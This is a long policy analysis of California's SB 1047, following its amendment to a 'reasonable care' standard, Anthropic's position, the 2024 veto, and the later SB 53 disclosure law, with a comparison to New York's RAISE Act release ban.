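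In August 2024, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", according to the supporters' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The final text, which the policy database AGORA reproduces as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), no longer contained the definition of "reasonable assurance". Developers still had to plan their tests before training, but they no longer had to say in advance which results would be good enough.

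## Reasonable care: the August 2024 rewrite and who asked for it

On 15 August 2024, the Assembly Appropriations Committee approved SB 1047 by 11 votes to 3, with a long set of amendments. The legislative tracking site FastDemocracy dates the amended text to 19 August and further changes to 22 August, six days before the Assembly passed the bill. The August amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout. They also dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, removed the penalty of perjury, and limited civil penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

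Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the new wording in the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that models can behave in unexpected ways, that nobody can foresee every harm, and that reasonable care was the most common standard in tort law, which covers civil claims for injury. Calvin credited the amendments to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Many of the amendments closely follow a letter that the AI company Anthropic had sent the committee three weeks earlier, although Anthropic had wanted to use "reasonable care" more narrowly than Wiener did.

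### Careful developers and dangerous models

According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the July version of the bill required a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the final text, the protocol had to set out protections that, if the developer carried them out, would fulfil its duty to take "reasonable care to avoid producing" such a model. The duty also covered derivatives and harms that a model "materially enabled" as well as those it caused.

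This sentence joins two tests, one of the risk the model poses and one of the developer's efforts to avoid producing such a model. To show a breach of the duty, the state would have needed to find fault with the developer's conduct as well as the model.

Suppose a company hires two outside laboratories to test whether its new model helps people make pathogens. It also has specialists remove the model's refusals and test it again, and it fixes the weaknesses they find. Everyone it consults thinks the remaining risk is small, so it releases the model. Six months later, a graduate student connects the model to a new protein-design program and finds that it can guide a novice past a step that none of the earlier testers could get past. The model was dangerous when the company released it, so the company would have broken a law that required models to be safe. But it would probably not have breached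 a duty of reasonable care, because a sensible company in its position would have missed the problem too.

Reasonable assurance fell between these two standards. The company in this example could have argued that its evidence justified confidence in the model, even though that confidence proved misplaced. The August change would have mattered more if the outside laboratories had reported that no available test could settle the question. The company would then have had no assurance to offer, but it could still have argued that it had done everything a careful developer could.

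That argument would not always have succeeded, because reasonable care can require a company to hold back. A pharmacist who can't read a prescription is not being careful if she makes her best guess. thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote that a developer that couldn't put appropriate safeguards in place through reasonable care should stop until it had fixed the problem. The company would also have had trouble calling itself careful if it kept offering the model unchanged after the graduate student published her finding.

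How much care is reasonable depends on what is at stake. thezvi pointed out that the standard balances costs against benefits, and American judges have sometimes expressed this as a formula in which a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of preventing it. If a $2 million round of testing would lower the chance of a $500 million cyberattack by one percentage point, it would save $5 million on average, and a company that skipped it would look careless. If it would lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would save $500,000, less than the testing costs. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well for frontier models, so in practice a jury would have been choosing between experts. Still, mass casualties are so harmful that even a small reduction in their likelihood could justify an expensive delay.

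The change also affected what a developer had to do about unclear test results, which had counted against it in July. The bill's final text required a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care to evaluate" whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk. A company that ran a rigorous experiment and got an ambiguous result would have failed the July standard but met the final one. It would then have had to decide how a careful developer should respond to that result, and the bill gave no guidance beyond the general duty and the separate release ban.

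Some duties applied regardless of how much care a developer took. It had to publish its protocol, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and be able to shut its model down. Careful testing would not have excused a company that reported an incident on the fifth day.

### The four factors

The final text did not define reasonable care. It listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken it:

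- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had implemented and followed that protocol;
- how the protocol, both as written and as carried out, measured up against those of other companies with models of similar power;
- how well and how rigorously the developer had looked into the risk of critical harm, recorded it, assessed it and dealt with it.

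Similar factors had appeared in the June version only as suggested jury instructions. In August, Wiener made them part of the legal standard itself.

All four were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer with an excellent protocol could therefore still lose if, for example, it had ignored a specific warning from one of its engineers, and a developer with a mediocre protocol could win if its actual precautions were better than its paperwork. The bill offered no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would guarantee a developer protection from liability. This made the standard harder to game, but lawyers could never have told a company that it had definitely done enough.

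The quality of a developer's protocol counted separately from whether the developer had followed it, so a company that promised only two easy tests and completed both would still have had to explain why it had promised so little. If a court had looked only at whether developers followed their protocols, that company would have fared better than one that promised ten demanding tests and completed nine.

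The fourth factor covered dangers that the protocol had missed. If a company's staff noticed during training that a model was unexpectedly good at finding software vulnerabilities, and nobody looked into it because the protocol dealt only with biology, the protocol's quality would have been a poor defence. The bill also required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from organizations such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. thezvi called this a weak requirement because a developer could consider guidance and then reject it. But the developer would have had to give a court some reason for rejecting it.

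#### Comparison with other developers

The comparison with peers could have made the standard stricter or looser, depending on what the peers did. Suppose five companies build models of similar power, and four pay outside experts to try to remove their models' safeguards before every release. The fifth would struggle to explain why it didn't. If none of the five did this, skipping it would have looked normal, even if they were all taking the same bad risk.

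Courts have long dealt with this problem in negligence cases. In 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried such radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The words "not conclusive" left a California court free to rule the same way about AI developers.

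The comparison group would have been small. In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) listed four companies that had already adopted policies broadly similar to SB 1047's protocols: itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. It added that 16 companies had committed at a summit in Seoul that May to publish such policies. With so few peers, one company's decision to adopt an expensive safeguard could have raised the standard for the rest. Safety-minded companies would have had some influence over their rivals, but every company would also have had a reason to discourage others from adopting such a safeguard first.

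If one developer's model had been a generation ahead of the rest, there would have been no protocol from another developer of a "comparably powerful" model to compare with its own, and the court would have had to rely on the other three factors. For other developers, the August amendments would have made comparison easier by requiring developers to publish their protocols, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and confidential information. The Attorney General could have demanded the unredacted versions.

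### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

Anthropic wrote to Buffy Wicks, the chair of the Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood but would if the legislature adopted all the company's proposed amendments. It agreed with the bill's sponsors that future models were likely to pose catastrophic risks and that private companies did not have strong enough incentives to manage those risks without regulation.

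Anthropic's main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could sue a company for large penalties because its protocol did not provide reasonable assurance, even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic thought this might suit a mature industry with known best practices. It argued that in AI safety those practices were still "the subject of original scientific research", and that the state could easily be wrong about which precautions worked. Companies would then, in its view, spend their time complying with rules that were burdensome, useless or both.

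Anthropic supported this argument with its own experience. Its leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The policy was less than a year old and, according to Anthropic, the first of its kind. When the company first applied the policy to a product launch, it found many ambiguities. If the people who wrote the policy could not anticipate how it would work, state officials who had never built a frontier model were unlikely to do better.

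In place of pre-harm enforcement, Anthropic proposed a system based on deterrence:

1. Companies training models at a cost of more than $100 million would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol, but the state would not prescribe or enforce its contents.
2. Before any harm, the state would mainly enforce honesty: it would check that companies had published their protocols and were not misrepresenting whether they followed them.
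3. After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its protocol had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if somebody else had misused the model.

The detailed proposals also let the state act against a company that failed to implement its protocol and against imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety.

Anthropic defended the liability proposal by contrasting AI models with laptops. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, no court would hold the manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This was a substantial concession, since Anthropic itself could have faced such a lawsuit.

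Anthropic's own premise weakens the proposal. If best practices do not yet exist, it is hard to prove after a disaster that a company fell short of them. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies published their plans and learned from one another, but a catastrophe might come first. To avoid that difficulty, the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, argued in a commentary on the earlier "reasonable assurance" text that developers should face consequences for a catastrophe whether or not the Attorney General could prove their safety plans inadequate. Under such a rule, developers would bear the risk of the science being immature.

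A penalty imposed after a catastrophe may also come too late to deter. A company that expects the catastrophe to bankrupt it anyway has little reason to fear an additional fine, and a later judgment does not help people killed by a pathogen. thezvi accepted the post-harm penalties as a compromise but still found it "rather scary" to reserve serious fines until after a disaster.

Anthropic also had a stake in the bill. SB 1047 would have regulated the company, which had already written the kind of plan it was asking the law to require. That is a reason to look at which of its requests the legislature accepted, but it doesn't make Anthropic's argument about immature science wrong. Other developers also had difficulty specifying good tests.

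### What the legislature accepted

Anthropic wanted the state to stop judging the content of protocols before any harm occurred, and it used "reasonable care" for the standard a court would apply after a catastrophe. Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" but applied the new standard from before training onwards. The state could still claim that a protocol was inadequate, but it would have to show that the developer had been careless.

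| Anthropic's request | What the final text did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Limited the main civil penalties to actual harm or imminent threats, but allowed injunctions for any violation | Partly adopted |
| Leave the contents of protocols to companies | Let companies choose their methods, but kept a list of required contents and a duty of reasonable care | Partly adopted |
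| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care after a catastrophe | Included it among the four factors, without restricting it to catastrophes | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency and kept a supervisory board | Partly adopted |
| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with the Division | Required publication, with a copy for the Attorney General and access to the full version | Adopted |
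| Expect less precision and reproducibility from tests planned before training | Moved the record of specific tests to before release, but still required enough detail for others to replicate them | Partly adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has met its testing duties | Exempted training and reasonable evaluation from the pre-release duties | Adopted |
| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Removed them | Adopted |
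| Remove uniform pricing rules for computing power and models | Removed them | Adopted |
| Remove customer checks by cloud computing providers | Kept them | Refused |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Protected reports of any breach of the safety duties, and of unreasonable risks even where nobody had broken the law | Refused |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Kept them, but let contractors' staff use the developer's own reporting process | Partly adopted |
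| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Set a $10 million floor alongside a computing threshold, without the 10% test | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model's weights with secure storage as a remedy | Dropped the explicit reference to deletion, but did not add secure storage | Partly adopted |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and remove its catch-all clause | Added no such exclusion to the definition and kept the catch-all | Refused |
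| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents | Kept 72 hours | Refused |

Anthropic's clearest wins were on perjury, pricing and publication, none of which determined how safe a model had to be. Its central request was that the state not judge whether protocols were good enough until something had gone wrong. On that request, it won a large reduction in penalties, but the underlying duty remained, with only its standard changed.

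### Anthropic's verdict of 21 August

Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature adopted every amendment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote a second letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August. In it, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which is a fair summary of the table. Anthropic had concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but Amodei wrote that the company was not certain of this, and he did not ask Newsom to sign.

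Anthropic listed three benefits in the letter. Companies would have to adopt protocols and be honest about them, when some had adopted none and others were vague about theirs. They would have a reason to make the protocols effective, because their liability would depend partly on the protocols' quality. They would also have a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. Anthropic now thought that companies like itself could feasibly comply, and the amendments had greatly reduced its worry that the bill would slow innovation.

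Anthropic's remaining concerns were mostly about enforcement before harm occurred. The Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction, and auditors would have to check compliance with every duty in the bill, including the duty of reasonable care. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, and Anthropic feared it could use them to bring back the prescriptive standards the company had objected to in July. Anthropic thought these burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint.

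Amodei also wrote that a law requiring only transparency would not be enough, because companies could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. He wanted a stronger incentive as well, and suggested it could come from liability, private regulators or insurance rules. He thought more prescriptive rules could make sense in perhaps two or three years, once the industry had settled on better practices.

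### Weaker than what?

Most commentators described the move to reasonable care as a concession. thezvi called it "a more relaxed standard". In *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, written for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, AI governance journalist Caitlin Andrews described lawmakers "relaxing the language" but noted that the legislature had not taken all of Anthropic's suggestions. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* listed the change among industry victories, remarking that developers "must only take" reasonable care.

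The sponsors' side said developers already had to meet the standard. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide to the amended bill, says that ordinary tort law already made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm, and that SB 1047 provided "more clarity". The research institution Brookings similarly said that the bill "largely clarifies" what reasonable care means for frontier developers and does not add burdensome new standards. This argument helped answer companies that feared an unfamiliar duty, but it raised the question of why California needed a statute to require what the law already required.

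One answer is that existing law was less settled than this suggests. A court might not have held a developer responsible for a stranger's bioweapon attack. It might have treated the model like the laptop in Anthropic's example and found that the developer owed no duty, however careless it had been. SB 1047 would have created an express duty to guard against such misuse, including misuse of modified copies. Anthropic counted this among the bill's benefits in its August letter, writing that developers "may share responsibility for foreseeable downstream risks" and that a published protocol would make it easier to judge how much care they had taken.

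The bill would also have applied earlier than tort law, which normally allows a negligence claim only after someone has been harmed. Under SB 1047, a developer that trained a covered model without a careful plan would have violated the law even if the model proved harmless, and the Attorney General could have sought an injunction. The bill did not require critical harm to have occurred or be imminent before the Attorney General could seek an injunction, although Brookings wrote that the Attorney General could now sue only in those cases. It placed a limit of that kind on its main civil penalties.

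The disagreement therefore depends largely on what one compares the August text with. It required less than the July text, because a developer no longer needed evidence that justified confidence in its model, but more than a developer could be sure tort law required. The sponsors and the critics who called the bill weaker were both right, though the sponsors' description of the amendment as a clarification omits that some developers who would have failed the July standard could have passed the new one.

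It is harder to judge how many would have done so. The June and July texts had already ruled out any demand for certainty, and a reasonable developer facing a possible catastrophe would often want the same evidence that reasonable assurance required. The two standards would lead to different decisions only when the evidence was inconclusive and a careful company would release the model anyway. Consumer advocates who thought the bill had lost force were concerned mainly with enforcement. Consumer Watchdog described the amendments as loosening legal liability and cited the new limit on lawsuits before a catastrophe. A company deciding how much to spend on testing would probably have given more weight to the smaller risk of a fine than to the change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care.

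Some opponents thought the August amendments had changed very little. In *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), the Los Angeles Times quoted Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who called them "more about optics than substance" and thought they did little for academics and open-source developers. The California Chamber of Commerce similarly argued on its policy page, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the changes affected only peripheral parts of the bill and that developers would still have been liable for any potential harm from models built on theirs.

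That overstates the final text. A developer accused of failing to prevent someone else's misuse could have defended itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care over its safeguards. The complaint is stronger for open-weight models. Their developers no longer had to find evidence that every modified copy was safe, which had perhaps been impossible. But they still had to decide whether a careful company would publish a model's weights without knowing what other people would build from them, and none of the four factors settled that question before release.

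## The veto of SB 1047 and California's turn to disclosure

The August amendments did not win over SB 1047's main opponents. From mid-August, OpenAI, several trade associations and members of Congress from the governor's own party publicly opposed the bill or asked Newsom to veto it. Hardly any of them discussed the reasonable care standard. Most objected to a state regulating frontier models at all, or to a law about how companies build models instead of how people use them, and rewording the standard could not have answered either objection.

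### Opponents and supporters of the amended bill

OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August, the day of Anthropic's second letter. In OpenAI's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to manage, and that states competing for the same specialists would dilute that expertise. He also warned that engineers would leave California. He accepted that states could legislate on narrower problems such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

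Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state officials enforcing safety and security protocols but did not claim that OpenAI would be unable to write one or to take reasonable care. Wiener also described the bill as asking companies to formalise safety evaluations they had already publicly promised, in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024). This understates the change, because a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, whereas the Attorney General could have sued over a breach of SB 1047.

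A coalition of trade and policy groups objected to placing any duty on developers, even a mild standard of care. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that the bill's supporters had amended it in good faith, but argued that the amendments could not fix its basic fault, which was that "it regulates model development instead of misuse". The signatories included the Bay Area Council, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, according to Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

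Other business groups concentrated on cost and timing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said that open-source developers might find them impossible to meet. *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), from the software and electronics trade associations SIIA and CTA, predicted damage to innovation, the state's economy and national security. Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported that venture capitalists, startups and large technology companies considered the bill an overreach for such a young technology.

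The members of Congress came closest to criticising the requirement to demonstrate safety itself. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said that the bill relied on guidance that did not exist, and that developers also lacked the standardised evaluations they would need to confirm with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She also saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. Lofgren was writing about the July text, which used a "reasonable assurance" standard, and her point about immature tests has less force against a standard of reasonable care.

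Eight California Democrats, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes Lofgren's view that the bill had "very little public safety benefit", and ArcaMax's reprint of the article quotes the group's complaint that it was "difficult if impossible to certify certain outcomes" without undermining users' rights. The letter came out on the day the bill cleared a key Assembly committee, according to Industry Insider's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, so its signatories had probably worked from the older wording. The new wording evidently did not satisfy all of them, because Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo wrote to the Assembly's Speaker four days later, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive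 California AI Bill*.

Wiener's office answered the national security argument by citing endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had directed the Defense Department's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. The three advocacy groups that had sponsored the legislation continued to support it, and Anthropic had said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

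### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Most of the reasons he gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) concerned which models and uses the bill covered. The message did not mention reasonable care, the release ban or the burden of proof.

Newsom first objected that the bill set its threshold by cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

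The complaint that small models can be dangerous too implies that the bill covered too little and should have been extended, whereas the complaint that it burdened harmless uses implies that it covered too much. The second complaint also misdescribes the bill, whose safety duties concerned the risk of critical harm from a model as a whole. A developer would not have had to make a separate safety case for a harmless use such as summarising emails. Newsom came closest to calling the standard too strict when he used the word "stringent", but he was discussing the bill's scope.

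Newsom's other main reason was a lack of evidence. He would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which he did not explain but presumably means a study of how the technology and its dangers are developing. The safety showing in SB 1047 started from the idea that a developer should resolve doubts about its own model before escaping further duties, whereas Newsom wanted lawmakers to have better evidence of the danger before they imposed those duties. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a disaster before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe, enforceable consequences.

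Newsom also rejected OpenAI's central argument, saying that a California-only approach might well be warranted while Congress failed to act. He was closer to Lofgren, and both wrote of the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". The shared phrase doesn't prove that he borrowed it, but Roll Call reported that he vetoed the bill at the urging of critics including the eight House Democrats, Google and Mozilla.

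SB 1047's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback and promised to keep working on legislation (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

### What the working group recommended

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the group's final report of June 2025 at length in its analysis of SB 53 that July.

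The group argued for transparency because AI companies know more about their own models than anyone else does. Tobacco companies were in a similar position, and they concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. The group wanted outsiders to see how developers assess risks, what they do about them, and how the two connect. For harm after release, it proposed requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so.

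The group did not think transparency was enough. A developer can disclose only what it has found out, and the group thought developers alone could not fully understand such a new technology. It recommended assessment by independent third parties, who could bring in far more people and a wider range of expertise. Commenters on its draft had warned that third-party assessment was immature, with few agreed standards and poor access to the models.

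The group went no further than disclosure on safety showings before release. It wrote that "transparency into the safety cases used to assess risk" would clarify how developers justify their decisions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, which is very close to what "safety showing" means here. But asking to see developers' safety cases is different from requiring developers to make them or giving someone the power to reject a bad one. The group also cautioned that people might interpret pre-deployment assessments, "potentially undesirably", as assurances of safety.

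The passages that the committee and SB 53's sponsors quoted neither recommend nor argue against a duty to establish safety before release. The sponsors told the committee that the group had not endorsed any specific legislation. The group's work is good support for a disclosure law, but weak evidence that California's experts had considered and rejected a duty of care.

### How SB 53 became a disclosure bill, and what it lost

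When Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it imposed no disclosure duties. It protected whistleblowers and included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate passed it 37–0 before the wider debate about developers' duties reopened. On 8 July, three weeks after the working group's report, Wiener amended the bill to require large developers to publish their safety protocols and a report on each new model.

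One clause in the July text came close to requiring developers to show that their models were safe. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer had to publish its reasons for releasing it, how it made that decision, and the limitations of its assessments. Wiener agreed to committee amendments that extended this clause to every release and required developers to explain why their evidence led to their stated results. The sponsors traced the clause to the working group's sentence about safety cases.

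Suppose a company finds that its new model gives novices some help with a pathogen, but releases it because the company expects to catch misuse by monitoring accounts. Under the July wording, the company would have had to publish that reasoning and admit, for example, that it had never tested whether determined users could evade the monitoring. No official could have blocked the release because the argument was unconvincing, but other people could have criticized the argument publicly.

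The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to another clause, which required developers to describe how, if at all, they excluded harmless models from their protocols. They said it "inappropriately places the burden on developers to justify" leaving out models above the threshold. The dispute resembled the one over SB 1047's exemption and ended similarly. By September the clause was gone, and a large frontier developer's published framework had to apply to all its frontier models.

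The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the September changes as a response to "opposition concerns". They affected much more than that clause:

| Subject | July 2025, with the committee's amendments | 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for release | Publish the reasoning behind each decision to deploy, and the limitations of the assessments | Publish summaries of assessments and results; describe generally how reviews inform decisions to deploy |
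| Models used inside the company | Publish risk assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| First crossing of a danger threshold | Report it to the Attorney General | No separate duty to report |
| Companies with the full duties | Annual revenue above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney General may change the definition by regulation | Department of Technology may only advise the Legislature |
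| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

The September text also softened the ban on false statements and lowered the maximum penalty. It was broader in one respect, as it now required frontier developers below the revenue threshold to publish a short report of basic facts about each model.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and was the only frontier developer in the committee's register of supporters and opponents, which did not list OpenAI, Google or Meta. It favoured disclosure requirements over the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates", and argued that without a law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. In 2024 Amodei had called transparency alone insufficient. SB 53 went beyond transparency by making large developers liable to penalties for breaking their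 own frameworks, but it left them free to write weak ones. Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

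### Principle or politics

California dropped the safety showing for both reasons, though the documents support them at different stages. Principle best explains why disclosure came first. If nobody can test reliably for a danger, a law that requires proof of its absence may produce only paperwork, whereas published methods and incident reports could help people develop better tests. Lofgren and Anthropic had both said the science was immature, and Wiener could draw on the list of disclosures in the working group's report.

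That argument is much stronger against "reasonably exclude" or "reasonable assurance" than against reasonable care, which already allowed for the limits of the science. Newsom never explained why developers should not have to take reasonable care. He had also objected to regulating by size, and the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on the developer, but SB 53, which he signed, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test. The California Chamber of Commerce had quoted both Newsom and the working group on these points in opposing SB 53. He may have objected more to how much SB 1047 required of developers than to which developers it covered. Another possible explanation is that a poorly drawn threshold does less harm when the law mainly requires developers to publish documents.

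Wiener doesn't seem to have changed his mind about the importance of due care. The July text of SB 53 included a legislative finding that "collective safety will depend in part on large developers taking due care", but it didn't require them to do so. The bill's sponsors, two of which had also sponsored SB 1047, described the new requirements as minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily, likely to make the bill acceptable to a governor who had vetoed a stronger one. They did not tell the committee that a duty of care had been a mistake.

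The September cuts look more plainly political. Opponents argued that publishing detailed information would create a security risk, like a bank posting the location of its cameras online. That could justify redacting reports or making some of them confidential, but it does not explain why the audits were removed, since developers would have kept the full audit reports and sent the state only summaries. In July the committee had written that the bill's goals would "necessarily require third-party verification", and had delayed the audits until 2030 so that qualified auditors could emerge. In September it recorded their removal as a concession and did not argue that they had become unnecessary.

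## The ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk

Most of SB 1047 dealt with how a developer should prepare for a release. Only one clause banned the release itself, if the model still posed an unreasonable risk, and SB 53 also left that clause out. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 but voted the following year to repeal it.

### The clause in SB 1047

Every version of SB 1047 contained some form of this ban. In February 2024 it was among the duties of developers that could not make a positive safety determination. Foley & Lardner summarised it as a duty to refrain from using a model if there was an "unacceptable risk" that someone would use its hazardous capabilities, though the bill's word was "unreasonable". In June the Assembly committee deleted the exemption for models with a positive safety determination, and the ban then applied to every covered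 model.

The California Legislature put the ban in its own subdivision in the final text of SB 1047. A developer could not make a covered model, or a derivative of one, available for commercial or public use "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also could not use such a model itself, except for purposes exclusively related to training it, reasonably evaluating it, or complying with state or federal law.

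Without those exceptions, a developer could not have tested a dangerous model to find out how dangerous it was. But the word "exclusively" kept them narrow. Suppose a company's new model is so good at planning cyberattacks that it poses an unreasonable risk, and the company lets its engineers use it to write code for other products while logging the results as a test. The exceptions would not have covered that use because it has two purposes, so the engineers would have had to stop, even if no customer had ever used the model.

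Unlike the clauses around it, the ban did not mention reasonable care. Suppose a company builds the best safeguards known, tests them honestly, and learns that a determined user can still get past them in an afternoon and obtain help with a nerve agent. Even if the company had taken reasonable care over its safeguards, the ban would have prohibited it from releasing the model.

The Attorney General could have asked a court to enforce the ban before anyone was hurt, as the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) pointed out. But the state might have learned of the danger too late, because a developer's first statement of compliance was not due until 30 days after release. An employee was the most likely source of an earlier warning, and the bill protected workers who reported an unreasonable risk, but in most cases the ban would have depended on the developer deciding not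 to release the model.

### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical ...". Deploying a model meant using it or making it foreseeably available to others. The definition excluded training or developing the model, evaluating it or another frontier model, and complying with the law. These exceptions were looser than California's because the activity did not have to serve an exempt purpose exclusively and a developer could use one dangerous model to test another.

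| | SB 1047, as passed | RAISE Act, as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who the ban covered | Any developer of a covered model | Developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models |
| Harms | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, serious crimes by a model with limited human oversight, and other harms of comparable severity | CBRN weapons, and serious crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
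| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training | $10 million |
| Penalty without harm or an imminent threat | No | Yes |
| Court order to stop | Yes | Yes |

The ban in New York's RAISE Act covered fewer dangers than SB 1047's. Criminals might have a model write code that can shut down a power grid, then choose the target, review the code and launch the attack themselves. SB 1047 listed attacks of this kind, but the RAISE Act probably didn't cover them, because people remained in control throughout. A developer could therefore probably have released a model that made such an attack quite likely without breaking New York's ban. The act also had its own causation test for harms that other people inflict.

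The penalties differed too. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, California's maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million, ten times New York's. But New York's attorney general could have sought a penalty for the release alone, without any harm or imminent threat.

#### The safeguards duty

Alongside the ban, the RAISE Act required a large developer to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a model. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) lists the ban and the safeguards requirement as separate duties. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Atleson of the law firm DLA Piper combined them into a single duty to put safeguards in place and not to deploy a model before doing so.

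Hunton's reading fits the text better, because the ban did not mention safeguards. On Atleson's reading, a developer that had installed appropriate safeguards could release the model, while on Hunton's it also had to consider the remaining risk. The difference would have mattered for a model that nobody knows how to make safe. Its developer could argue that its safeguards were "appropriate" because no better ones existed, but that would not have exempted the model from the ban.

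The two clauses also applied at different times. The safeguards had to be in place before deployment, whereas the ban covered deployment itself, which was defined to include using a model and so could last for years. If a company learned six months after release that users had found a reliable way around its safeguards, the ban would probably have required it to stop using and offering the model until it had fixed the problem. This would have come too late for an open-weight model, because people would already have downloaded copies.

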